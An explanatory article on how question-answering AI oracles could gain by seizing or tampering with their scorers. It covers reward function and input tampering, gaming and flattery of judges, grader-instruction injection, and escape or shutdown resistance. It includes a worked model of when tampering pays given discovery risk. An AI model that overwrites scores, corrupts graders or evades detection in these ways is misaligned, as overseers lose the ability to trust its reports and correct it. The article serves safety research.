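# How question-answering AI systems could gain by controlling the mechanism that scores their answers

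## Oracles and how their answers are scored

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended way of affecting the world is to answer questions. A user might ask it what a share will cost next week or which treatment suits a patient. Developers usually build an oracle by scoring its answers and adjusting it so that later answers score higher. The score may depend on a person who grades the answer, a procedure that looks up what happened, or a number in a computer's memory. A system that can influence any of these could raise its score without answering well, and researchers have worried about this since at least 2012.

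*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) names two advantages that oracles, or question-answering systems, have over systems that act: an oracle does not directly affect the world, and it does no long-term planning. People decide whether to act on its answers. In the strict version described in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), engineers also "box" the oracle, so that a single output channel is its only contact with the outside.

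Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that a boxed system can still affect the world through its answers. A skilled enough system could use them to trick, bribe or blackmail its controllers into giving it more power. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that even an innocent answer, once somebody reads it and acts on it, becomes one of the causes of the events it describes, which is why people consult oracles at all. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore classes a question-answering language model in a persistent world as an agent whose actions are pieces of text.

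In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an oracle, still in development, whose training never uses the effects of its answers as a reward. They contrast this with training on human feedback, which in their view rewards answers for their effects on the evaluators' preferences.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a bank asks an oracle for the probability that a freight company will file for bankruptcy before 31 December, along with a page of reasons.

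1. The question goes in, with whatever documents the system may read.
2. The system answers: 30 percent, and a page of reasons.
3. Events take their course. The company files or it doesn't, and the bank, having read the answer, may call in a loan.
4. Evidence of the outcome appears, such as an entry in a court register or a notice on a news site.
5. Something turns the answer into a number. For the probability this is a resolution procedure: fixed steps and sources that later settle the correct answer and compare it with the one given. Here the procedure consults the register and the news site on 2 January and applies a formula. For the reasons it is a judge, meaning a person or a model that reads an answer and grades it.
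6. A computer records the result, the stored score.
7. The stored score shapes what the system does next. In training, an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more frequent. A system that plans would instead pick whichever answer it predicts will score best.

The scorer is everything that turns an answer into a score, including the judge or rule, the evidence used, and the place where the computer stores the result. The system could influence a judge with reasons that flatter them or sound better founded than they are. It could tamper with the resolution procedure, for example by getting a false notice onto the news site. If it can run code on the machine that stores the score, it could overwrite the score without changing anything else.

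If the system drives the freight company out of business, it changes the event it predicted, and the scorer still records that event correctly. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes how this might happen. A respected system predicts that a business will fail within a week, investors lose confidence, and the business fails. Researchers call a prediction that affects its own outcome performative.

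Step 7 has a consequence for how models behave after training, when developers often freeze them and stop scoring them. In their comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues argue that a frozen system still acts as if it were optimizing its training reward, so the incentives of the training set-up remain a guide to its behavior.

### Reward, episodes and honest forecasts

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the consequences of its actions, the score is called reward. The standard system chooses actions to maximize the expected sum of its rewards. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the intended reward from the observed reward. The intended reward would encourage the task the designers have in mind. The observed reward is what the scoring mechanism delivers, and the system optimizes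 this observed reward.

The sum covers one episode, the stretch of interaction whose rewards the system is built to maximize. If an episode covers a single question, the system gains nothing by using today's answer to make next year's questions easier. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this one-question limit crucial for one of their designs, an oracle restricted to a short list of safe answers. If its rewards were summed over many questions, such an oracle might give individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination. But a one-question episode can still be long. The freight-company episode lasts until January, and anything the answer causes before then can affect the score.

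The usual choice of formula for the resolution procedure is a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true estimate gives the best expected score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines this formally. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of reporting p when the outcome follows the probabilities q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q.

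The squared-error rule is strictly proper. It scores a report of p as −(p − o)², where o is 1 if the company files and 0 if it does not. Forecasters usually drop the minus sign and average over many questions, which gives the Brier score, where lower is better. Somebody who always says 50 percent gets 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes.

Suppose the system's true estimate is 30 percent. These are its prospects under four possible reports:

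| Report | Score if the company files | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 10% | −0.81 | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| 30% | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

An oracle maximizes its expected score by reporting its true estimate. If it reports p when its true estimate is q, its expected score is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when p = q. The second is the penalty for uncertainty, which is 0.21 in this case and doesn't depend on p.

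The expected penalty shrinks if the system learns more about the company, or if something makes the *recorded* outcome more certain. The scoring rule rewards honest predictions of what will be recorded, but it doesn't prevent the system from influencing the record. A system that could guarantee a record of "no filing" on 2 January, whatever the company did, would report a 0 percent chance of a filing and score 0, the highest possible score.

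*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) states that honesty is the only optimal response under a strictly proper scoring rule when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that once forecasts affect outcomes, every strictly proper rule has cases in which the best-scoring report is inaccurate.

Their example of a bank run shows a related problem. A newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response curve they chose, three forecasts match the actual chance of a run once published: 10, 60 and 90 percent. All three are equally accurate, but under the squared-error rule the expected penalty is 0.24 at 60 percent and 0.09 at the other two. The AI therefore scores better with the forecasts that make the outcome more predictable.

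### How to read a causal influence diagram

Much of the theory in this area uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, events and rewards whose arrows show what can affect what. In the reward-tampering paper's notation, squares are the system's decisions, circles are chance events, and diamonds are rewards. A solid arrow means causal influence. A dotted arrow into a square shows information the system has when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop.

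In the designers' picture of the freight company example, a square stands for the answer and a diamond for the stored score. Four circles stand for the question, the company's fate, the evidence available on 2 January, and the grade. A dotted arrow runs from the question to the answer. A solid arrow runs from the company's fate to the evidence. Solid arrows also run from the question, the answer and the evidence to the grade, and from the grade to the stored score.

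Directed paths in the diagram are routes that follow the arrows from the square to the diamond. An instrumental goal is something a system would bring about because it leads to more reward, and influencing an event can be one only if the event lies on a directed path. The designers' diagram has a single such path, which runs from the answer to the grade to the stored score. The evidence and the company's fate are not on it, so the system could gain nothing by influencing either.

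Real life may supply more arrows. If creditors read the answer and panic, an arrow runs from the answer to the company's fate. If the system can plant a notice on the news site, one runs from the answer to the evidence, and if it can write to the right disk, one runs straight from the answer to the stored score. Each of them opens a path that the designers did not want. (Some proposed remedies amount to cutting an arrow, for instance by hiding the answer until after the scoring.)

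This method is less suited to the judge, because the graph represents the influence of a sound argument and that of a flattering one with the same arrow, from answer to grade.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply the same analysis to a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. Through the second path, the system could earn clicks by making people more polarized and so easier to predict.

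An arrow in a diagram means that one thing *can* depend on another, but there may be no actual dependence, as when a news site ignores everything the oracle writes. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues say in the reward-tampering paper that a diagram can establish the absence of an instrumental goal, through a missing path, but never its presence. An existing path shows where to look for one, though a theorem in the 2019 paper on agent incentives proves that some choice of probabilities will always turn such a path into an incentive.

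### The warning of 2012

The worry about scorers predates the diagrams. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed the available methods for controlling an oracle and concluded that this limited form of AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but would remain potentially dangerous. They warned that an oracle motivated by rewards from human beings would come to see social engineering, or "seizing control of the source of the rewards", as most effective. The warning covers both manipulating the human judge and taking control of the rest of the scorer.

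This was a prediction about systems that did not yet exist. Five years later, Armstrong and O'Rourke turned the broader fear into a small formal model. In the model, at least one of the oracle's possible outputs leads to its release, and release brings the highest possible reward, so any intelligent oracle picks that output. This follows directly from the assumptions, which they made as pessimistic as possible so that a design safe under them would also be safe in easier cases. Their best-known remedy, the counterfactual oracle, rewards only answers that nobody reads. It relies on an automatic system that records the true outcome from a source fixed in advance, and they add that the design works only as long as nothing can manipulate that system.

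### Present systems that fit the picture

Of the AI systems in use, language models most resemble the oracles described in 2012, although many now also run code and operate other software. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three ways of rewarding them in training: human feedback, verification by a program, and rubrics.

With human feedback, people choose between answers, and training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. Anthropic still uses such choices, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid crowd workers. Other developers use a model's choices instead, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes as a way around the slowness of human labeling.

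A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one particular prompt. The weights are positive for things the answer should contain and negative for things it should avoid. A grader model decides which criteria the answer meets. As *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a formula then combines the verdicts into a number between 0 and 1, which training uses as the reward. In both of these methods, the scorer contains a judge.

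Verifiable answers come mostly from mathematics and programming, where a program compares the result with a known solution or runs the code. The answer key or set of tests serves as the resolution procedure. Developers also combine methods. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent large-scale projects that use rubrics, model-generated rewards and programmed checks. Whichever methods developers use, a computer must store the resulting score.

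Models in training sometimes mention that they are being graded, which is far short of influencing the grader. Anthropic screened training episodes for such mentions and found more of them in agentic coding tasks than in the environments meant to teach good conduct.

Some forecasting models closely resemble the freight-company example. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a Brier-score reward on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It outperformed all four frontier models they tested, though it only narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 against 0.256 on 265 questions). In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to improve a smaller model's Brier score by 27 percent. *AlphaBet* (2026) gives separate rewards for accuracy and correct formatting, much as the bank's oracle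 gets separate marks for its number and its reasons.

Afifi and colleagues, like *AlphaBet*, trained on questions that had already resolved, so the model's answer could not affect the event. *FutureWorld* (2026) removes that safeguard by training on live questions. Its agents search the web and give a probability. Once the real outcome is known, they receive minus the squared error as their reward, or −1 if they fail to give a valid number. The whole process from question to update therefore runs in the real world, although agents that can only search and report a number have very little leverage over the events or the record.

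## What counts as seizing the scoring mechanism

The bank's oracle can raise its score by learning more about the freight company, which is what the bank wants. It can also fill its reasons with phrases the judge happens to like, or get a false notice onto the news site. Only the false notice is a clear case of seizing the scorer. The definitions in the 2021 version of Everitt and colleagues' reward-tampering paper help explain why.

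### Two reward functions and a set of conditions

A reward function is a rule that turns the state of the world into a number. Let S_t be the state at time t, Θ_t the settings of the rule the computer is running at that time, and Θ_∗ the settings the designers intend. The observed reward is R(S_t; Θ_t), and the intended reward is R(S_t; Θ_∗). Both use the same state, so any difference between them comes from the settings.

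Designers seldom get the scoring rule right at first, so they run an approximation and correct it as they go. The running rule may therefore change for a good reason, because a user updates it, or for a bad one, because the system has interfered with it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish these cases using "intended conditions", which are the assumptions, stated or unstated, behind the designers' hope that the running rule will eventually match the intended one. Typical conditions are that the system leaves the source code alone and doesn't interfere with the feedback that trains the rule. Formally, the conditions are a set of state-action pairs, which list what the system may do in each situation. Reward function tampering means influencing the running rule by making one of these conditions fail.

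Interfering with the program's output also counts, so a system that overwrites the stored score is tampering with the reward function. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *REALab* that corrupting a function is no different from corrupting its output at every step if the system ends up observing the same feedback.

Reward input tampering corrupts the information a reward function receives, without changing the function itself. A reward function usually works from observations rather than direct access to the world, so designers rely on a relationship between those observations and the features of the world that matter for the task. This relationship can vary a little, as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows something else. The system tampers with the input when it pushes the relationship beyond the range the designers intended. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples,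 a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.

The reference to features that matter is necessary. If a robot holds a photograph in front of its camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the world as a whole hasn't changed. But the designers can no longer use it to observe what they care about.

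### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds only. The settings of the reward function sit on the grid itself, one for diamonds and one for rocks, and the agent observes this reward:

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

At the start, the reward settings are wrong and reward the agent for collecting rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the settings to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. If the agent steps on a setting's square, that setting flips between +1 and −1. The agent is meant not to walk around the user or step on the settings. An agent that maximizes observed reward breaks these conditions, sets both values to +1, and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it observes a reward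 of 2, while the intended reward is 0.

An agent also tampers when it walks around the user to avoid a correction, because this keeps a wrong rule in force even though the agent alters nothing.

Another version of the grid shows input tampering. The rule correctly rewards the agent for diamonds, but its only input is the four squares in the agent's view. The agent can add fake diamonds to that view, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and then go to the goal area, where the rule counts them even though the agent has no real diamonds.

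The same parts exist in the bank's case:

| Part of the definition | Rocks and diamonds | The bank's oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Running rule | The two settings on the grid | The squared-error formula; the judge's standards for the reasons |
| Intended rule | +1 for diamonds, −1 for rocks | Reward accurate forecasts and sound reasons |
| Information the rule receives | The four visible squares | The register, the news site, and what the judge believes about the company |
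| Intended conditions | The agent doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings | Nobody outside the bank edits the formula or the judge's standards; the register and the news site report what happened |
| Reward function tampering | Setting both values to +1 | Editing the formula, the judge's standards or the stored score |
| Reward input tampering | Taping fake diamonds to the lens | Planting a false notice |

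The judge is part of both the running rule and the information that rule receives, because it holds the standards and much of what is known about the company. It also reads the answer, which the oracle is supposed to write. Designers can forbid the agent in the grid from touching the settings, but they can't forbid an answer from influencing its own grade, so the intended conditions for a judge must specify which kinds of influence are acceptable.

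Seizing the scorer requires a gain in score as well as a broken condition. A system can tamper without gaining anything, and it can tamper by accident. Kumar and colleagues note that random exploration may corrupt a system's feedback even when the system has no incentive to tamper.

### Why somebody must first name the scorer

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. This description doesn't label any action as tampering. Without its labels, the grid is a world in which walking over certain squares makes rocks more valuable, and an agent that walks over them has found a good strategy. Everitt and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify reward function tampering in a standard Markov decision process. Someone must first specify which part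 of the environment is the reward function and which conditions it depends on.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the same behavior in terms of both the algorithm's objective and the designer's. Its model adds a corruption function, which takes the feedback a user really gave and returns the feedback that the system observes. An ordinary learning algorithm treats the corrupted feedback as its reward. A policy that maximizes this reward succeeds by the algorithm's measure, but it may be a complete failure for the designer, who wanted the user's real approval.

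In *wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that gets its reward when a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. (Wireheading is an older word for tampering, after experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their own brains.) Whether the trick counts as wireheading depends on what the developers want. It looks like wireheading at first, but if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector and the developers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, the same software is doing exactly what they wanted. Similarly, a developer could ask an oracle for text that fools a grader, in order to repair the grader, and such text would then be the right answer.

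Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, offer a definition that seems to need less knowledge of what the designers want. They call an action task-focused if it affects the observation only through the state of the world, so that O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′). This means that once we know the new state s′, also knowing the action a doesn't help us predict what the scorer will observe. Wireheading means exploiting an action that breaks this equation. They test a language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward, so it picks the observation directly.

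This works well when the boundary between the world and the measurement is obvious, but it isn't obvious for the bank's oracle, because the news site is also part of the world. If a modeler counts the site as part of the state, planting a false notice changes the state, the state determines the observation, and the equation still holds. The modeler can get the right verdict only by first deciding that the news site is there to measure something else.

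### Gaming, flattery and escape

Gaming exploits a flaw in the scorer without changing the scorer or its inputs. For example, a model can pad its answers if the grader favors long ones. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) contrasts gaming with tampering in models during training. Some models tampered by overwriting tests or deleting the checks inside them. Others gamed the checking program by leaving it unchanged and producing outputs that passed its checks without the reasoning that the task was meant to require.

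Usage varies a good deal. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines specification gaming as taking undesired actions that score highly, which also covers tampering. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward tampering among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. Even the 2021 paper isn't quite consistent, since it excludes gaming from reward tampering early on but later calls input tampering a variety of gaming.

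The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Africa and Ting argue that gaming calls for a better specification of what the designers want, while wireheading calls for a design in which the system can't control its reward signal. Even a perfect rubric doesn't help if the system can overwrite the result. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues say their remedies against tampering don't solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

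A system that games its tasks may go further, though. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language models were trained on tasks that were progressively easier to game, and then rewrote their own reward function in under one percent of cases.

Flattery usually counts as gaming, because it exploits a preference for agreement that the judge had before the oracle wrote anything. Wang and colleagues accordingly place flattery at the first and shallowest of their four levels of reward hacking, with padding and fancy formatting. They place manipulating the judge at the third level and rewriting tests at the fourth. Flattery becomes tampering if it changes the judge, for example by making them dependent on the oracle's praise.

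Escape is separate from seizing the scoring mechanism, because an oracle could leave its box without touching the scorer or corrupt a judge from inside the box. A system does both when it breaks out to control its score, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, where release brings the highest reward. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example, adapted from Bostrom. An AI runs a company through automated tools that the owners also rely on to see what is going on. Eventually it takes direct control of those tools, ignores commands to shut down, and keeps observing high rewards.

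### Hard cases: outcomes, keys and grading programs

In another example from Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper on agent incentives, a forecast of next week's share price can move the price once traders act on it. This is not tampering, because the price has really changed and the scorer reports it accurately.

Such forecasts can still do harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* attributes the danger to the choice they give the oracle. In its example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. A forecast of either 10 percent or 90 percent would become accurate once announced. By reporting one of them, the oracle makes a decision about her company that she didn't ask it to make. This problem comes from the oracle's power over outcomes, so it would remain even if nobody could tamper with the scorer.

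However, whether moving the share price counts as tampering depends on the question. If the bank asks whether a company is financially sound and the resolution procedure uses the share price as evidence, the price is a measurement of soundness. An oracle that moves the price without making the company any sounder has tampered with an input to the scoring.

Pressuring the person who reports the outcome is also input tampering, even if the oracle uses only words. Suppose the resolution procedure relies on a clerk, and the oracle's page of reasons contains a threat or a promise to that clerk. The company's fate stays the same, but the report no longer depends on it in the way the bank assumed. Kumar and colleagues describe a larger-scale example, in which an AI that manages an economy influences survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment doesn't.

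Reading the answer key is not tampering, because the key stays intact and the scorer still marks correct answers as correct. It does make the score a less reliable measure of the system's ability, which is a serious problem in an exam or in training. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which sorts examples from eleven public datasets into six categories of reward hacking, likewise classes extracting answer keys as "evaluation gaming". It treats the behavior as deception when the model then invents plausible working, as when an agent read the solution to a word puzzle from a file and made up a series of guesses.

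Rewriting the answer key is tampering. If the key is a list of correct answers used by a fixed rule, the system has corrupted the rule's input. If the key is a set of tests that a program runs, the tests are more naturally seen as part of the rule, so the system has changed the rule itself. Whether the system changed the input or the rule matters little, because an intended condition has failed in both cases.

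Quan and colleagues draw this line differently, reserving "reward tampering" for changes to the code that computes the reward, such as making a grading function always return a pass. They class modified tests as evaluation gaming, and altered timeouts or test runners as "environment exploitation". All of these can be tampering under the 2021 definition, so anyone comparing tampering rates across studies has to check how each study classified modified tests.

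A text string that makes a model grader return full marks is harder to classify, because the oracle has only submitted an answer and the grader's weights and rubric haven't changed. But using a permitted channel doesn't rule out tampering. Everitt and colleagues' examples of reward function tampering include a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. Every move is legal in the game, but the code could rewrite the score.

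The sensible test is whether the grader is still applying its rubric. If a meaningless string gets a high score because the grader applies the rubric badly, this is gaming. If the string contains an instruction to ignore the rubric and award full marks, and the grader follows it, the oracle has replaced the rule for that answer. This is reward function tampering, even if the next answer is graded fairly. Some real strings fall in between. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) mentions structured gibberish that won high scores for trivial models by disrupting the evaluation templates.

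### Hard cases: judges

Persuading the judge of something true is not tampering. The bank employs a judge because a judge can respond to good reasons. If the oracle points out that the freight company lost its largest customer in October, and the judge checks this and raises the grade, the scoring has worked as the bank intended.

An answer that persuades the judge of something false may or may not be tampering. Designers expect ordinary mistakes, such as a misread figure, and these fall inside the intended range of variation. A poor argument that the judge should have seen through is gaming, because it exploits existing carelessness. But if the oracle cites a court filing that doesn't exist, and the judge can't check it, the answer corrupts the judge's information about the company, much as the fake diamond corrupted the view through the lens. This is input tampering whether or not the system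 meant to deceive, because the definition contains no test of intent.

An answer that changes the judge's standards for later questions is reward function tampering if it bypasses the process by which the bank sets those standards. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that persuades its user to distrust sources that are more likely to criticize it, after which the user judges by a different rule. If each episode covers only one question, the oracle gains no score from this, so it has tampered with the judge without seizing the scorer.

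But an oracle might also teach the judge something. It might explain that a forecast of bankruptcy should start from how often similar companies fail, and the judge might grade more sensibly from then on. Under the definition, whether this counts as seizing the scoring mechanism depends on whether the bank wanted its judge to learn from the answers. Most banks will not have thought about it. The intended conditions can be tacit, and people have to work out afterwards what the designers would have said about a case that nobody foresaw.

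### Persuading a judge or corrupting one

The definition is weakest when a judge does the scoring. Designers can write "do not edit" for a file or a formula, but a rule for a judge would have to list the acceptable answers in every situation, which amounts to deciding what counts as fair persuasion.

In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues consider a definition of manipulation as "intentional and covert influence". Covert means include appeals to a person's biases and emotions. A system trained on human approval has no reason to avoid such means, even if it doesn't aim for them in particular, and they may be the easiest way to get a good grade.

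A reader commented on the post that nobody can define "covert" objectively, because anything could appeal to the wrong person's biases. The reader proposed a boundary instead, like a bacterium's membrane. Influence would be fine if the person let it in and manipulation if it cut through the boundary. A respondent said that all information changes the recipient's brain, so it is hard to define a boundary that only manipulation would bypass, and thought "covert" should mean roughly that the influence bypasses rational deliberation.

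This is probably the most useful of the proposals, though it shifts the difficulty to defining "rational". Kumar and colleagues instead measure corruption as the gap between the preferences a user reports and the user's idealized preferences "prior to any manipulation". That helps in a simulation, where the experimenter knows the right answer, but using it in real life requires us to know already what manipulation is.

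A rough test is whether the judge would stand by the grade after learning how the answer got it. A judge who discovered that a court filing was invented would not. The test fails when the answer has changed the judge's standards, because the judge may then stand by the grade anyway.

Designers can also fall back on rules they can check, such as requiring that every cited document exist and that no answer address the judge personally. These rules would catch the threat to the clerk and the invented filing, but they would miss one of the simplest examples given by Ward and colleagues, a credible-sounding summary that leaves out key points, because every sentence in it could be true.

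## Why control of the scorer can pay more than good answers

Nothing in these definitions implies that an oracle would ever seize its scorer. The argument that the bank's oracle would do so needs five premises:

1. The oracle chooses its answers for their expected score.
2. At least one answer it could give would influence the scorer.
3. It can find such an answer.
4. That answer scores better, on average, than an honest one.
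5. Nothing else deters the oracle from giving it.

If all five premises hold, the oracle gives the tampering answer. This conclusion follows logically, so the disagreements are about the premises, and the argument no longer applies if a designer can reliably make one of them false. Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, in which release brings the highest reward, assumes all five, but for real systems each one needs support.

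### Which things are worth controlling

Causal influence diagrams help most with the premise that some answer would influence the scorer. In their 2019 paper on agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues define an "intervention incentive". Imagine that the system, besides choosing its answer, could also decide how some other item in the diagram, X, behaves. It has an intervention incentive on X if

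best expected reward with control of X > best expected reward without it.

They prove a graphical test for this. The test first deletes every dotted arrow that carries information the system has no use for. An intervention incentive on X is then possible if and only if a directed path still leads from X to the reward. The deletion matters in cases like their example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake using a step counter. The program also receives an estimate of walking distance, but that estimate comes entirely from the step count, so the program would gain nothing by controlling it.

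The diagram of a question-answering system shows the question, the answer, the state of the world, and the reward, which depends on the other three. Because people read the answer, it can also affect the state of the world. Since the reward depends on that state, the test allows an incentive to influence it, and the system can do so through its answer.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the system "wants to influence the world state", for example with a self-fulfilling prophecy. This conclusion is stronger than their theorem supports, because a path makes an incentive possible but not certain.

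If the diagram shows no path from a variable to the reward, the oracle has no incentive to influence that variable. For example, if the mood of the bank's staff can't affect the reward, the oracle gains nothing by improving their mood. This reasoning is reliable only if the diagram is correct.

"State of the world" is also broad enough to include the company's fate, the court register and the news site, so the test gives the same result for bankrupting the company and for faking the notice. A designer worried about tampering has to draw the company's fate separately from the register and the news site. Some intervention incentives are harmless. The calorie program would benefit from better firmware in the step counter, and the bank's oracle from fuller company accounts, because each would then have better information.

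The 2019 definition ignores whether the system can affect X at all. An oracle whose forecast stays in a sealed envelope until January would still gain from controlling the company's fate, if only it could. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) therefore brought in the ways a decision can affect X, and in 2021 Everitt and colleagues refined this into the "instrumental control incentive". Take the best answer the oracle could give and keep all its effects except one: let X behave as it would have after some other answer. Call the resulting reward U′ and the ordinary reward U. The oracle has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal way of answering,

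E[U′] ≠ E[U].

Suppose the oracle's best move is to forecast a 0 percent chance of a filing and to write something in its reasons that guarantees a record of "no filing", which earns it full marks. If the record instead came out as it would have after an ordinary answer, with a 30 percent chance of a filing, the same forecast would be badly wrong 30 percent of the time. The expected reward would change, so the oracle has an instrumental control incentive on the record.

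The graphical test for the newer concept is simpler. The incentive is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the answer, through X, to the reward:

| X | Can the answer affect X? | Does X affect the reward? | Intervention incentive (2019) | Instrumental control incentive (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's fate, forecast published | Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Company's fate, forecast sealed until scoring | No | Yes | Possible | Ruled out |
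| Mood of the bank's staff | Yes | No | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Neither test measures how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper. Both tests give the same result whether a path is worth a thousandth of a point or the whole score.

### How much control is worth

To compare control with honesty we need numbers. Add 1 to the squared-error score, so that a perfect forecast earns 1 and the worst possible forecast earns 0. An honest oracle that gives an event probability p still expects to pay the penalty for uncertainty, so its expected score is

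1 − p(1 − p).

An oracle with full control of the record can make it match the forecast and score 1. If the oracle would otherwise give the event probability p, control raises its expected score by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when the oracle is already 99 percent sure.

Tampering also has costs. Let d be the probability that somebody discovers it and sets the oracle's scores to zero. Let c be the fixed cost of gaining control, measured in points, such as the marks the oracle loses while it works out how to get at the news site. Let N be the number of questions it will then control, all equally uncertain. Control brings an expected total of N(1 − d) − c, and honesty brings N[1 − p(1 − p)]. Control pays when

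d + c/N < p(1 − p).

Here are some results for a 10 percent risk of discovery and a fixed cost of 3 points:

| Honest belief p | Expected score for honesty | Value of full control | Questions needed before control pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 21 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 28 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.09 | Never pays |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | Never pays |

Hard questions increase the incentive to control the scorer, because an honest forecaster loses the most points when the odds are even. Having many questions to answer also increases it, because the oracle takes the fixed loss from gaining control only once but benefits on every question. With only one question and the same risk of discovery, that fixed loss would have to be below 0.15 points for control to be worthwhile, even at 50-50 odds.

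More capable oracles may have less to gain from controlling the scorer. An oracle that learns enough about the freight company to move from 30 percent to 1 percent already has most of what control could have brought it. But the same ability might also make it easier to tamper with the scorer and avoid discovery.

Under this scoring rule, an oracle has little to gain from slightly influencing a very uncertain event. An oracle that raises an outcome's probability from 50 to 60 percent gains only 0.01, while one that raises it from 90 to 100 percent gains 0.09. Most of the gain comes from the last steps toward guaranteeing which outcome is recorded.

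If the judge would give an honest page of reasons 0.6 out of 1, the oracle could gain up to 0.4 by controlling the judge. An oracle that writes better reasons has less to gain from corrupting the judge.

The formula also suggests how much checking is enough. Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, a discovery rate above 25 percent means that control lowers the oracle's expected score on every question, however many questions there are. Harsher penalties lower that threshold. If discovery brings a score of −9 instead of zero, a rate above 2.5 percent is enough. But the penalty has to be recorded in the oracle's score, and an oracle that controls the stored score could erase the penalty.

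The lesson about long horizons needs a qualification because, in the formula, the oracle risks discovery only once. Suppose instead that every question carries a 1 percent chance of discovery, after which the oracle never scores again, and that control has no other drawback. Over ten even bets, the oracle expects about 9.5 points from control and 7.5 from honesty, but over a hundred it expects about 63 from control and 75 from honesty. When the risk accumulates like this, a far-sighted oracle does better by staying honest unless it can make discovery almost impossible.

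### The magic box

A system also has to find a way to control its score. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover one itself. They study an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes.

In one example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly reports how good the world is. A camera pointed at the box provides the number to the agent as its reward. This removes the usual difficulty of putting human wishes into a formula, because the box measures exactly what people want.

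The agent still has to work out where reward comes from. Reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. The two numbers have always matched, so both hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. Cohen discusses both hypotheses at length in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview.

The agent can test the box hypothesis against the camera hypothesis by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. It then receives that number as its reward, which refutes the box hypothesis. No experiment can refute the camera hypothesis in the same way, since every reward has to come through the camera. Cohen and colleagues make the more general point that the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied people, and no observation can prove it wrong.

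From then on, the agent maximizes what the camera sees. According to The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short account of the paper, the agent is expected to end up competing with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. It can always use more energy to make its camera a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference.

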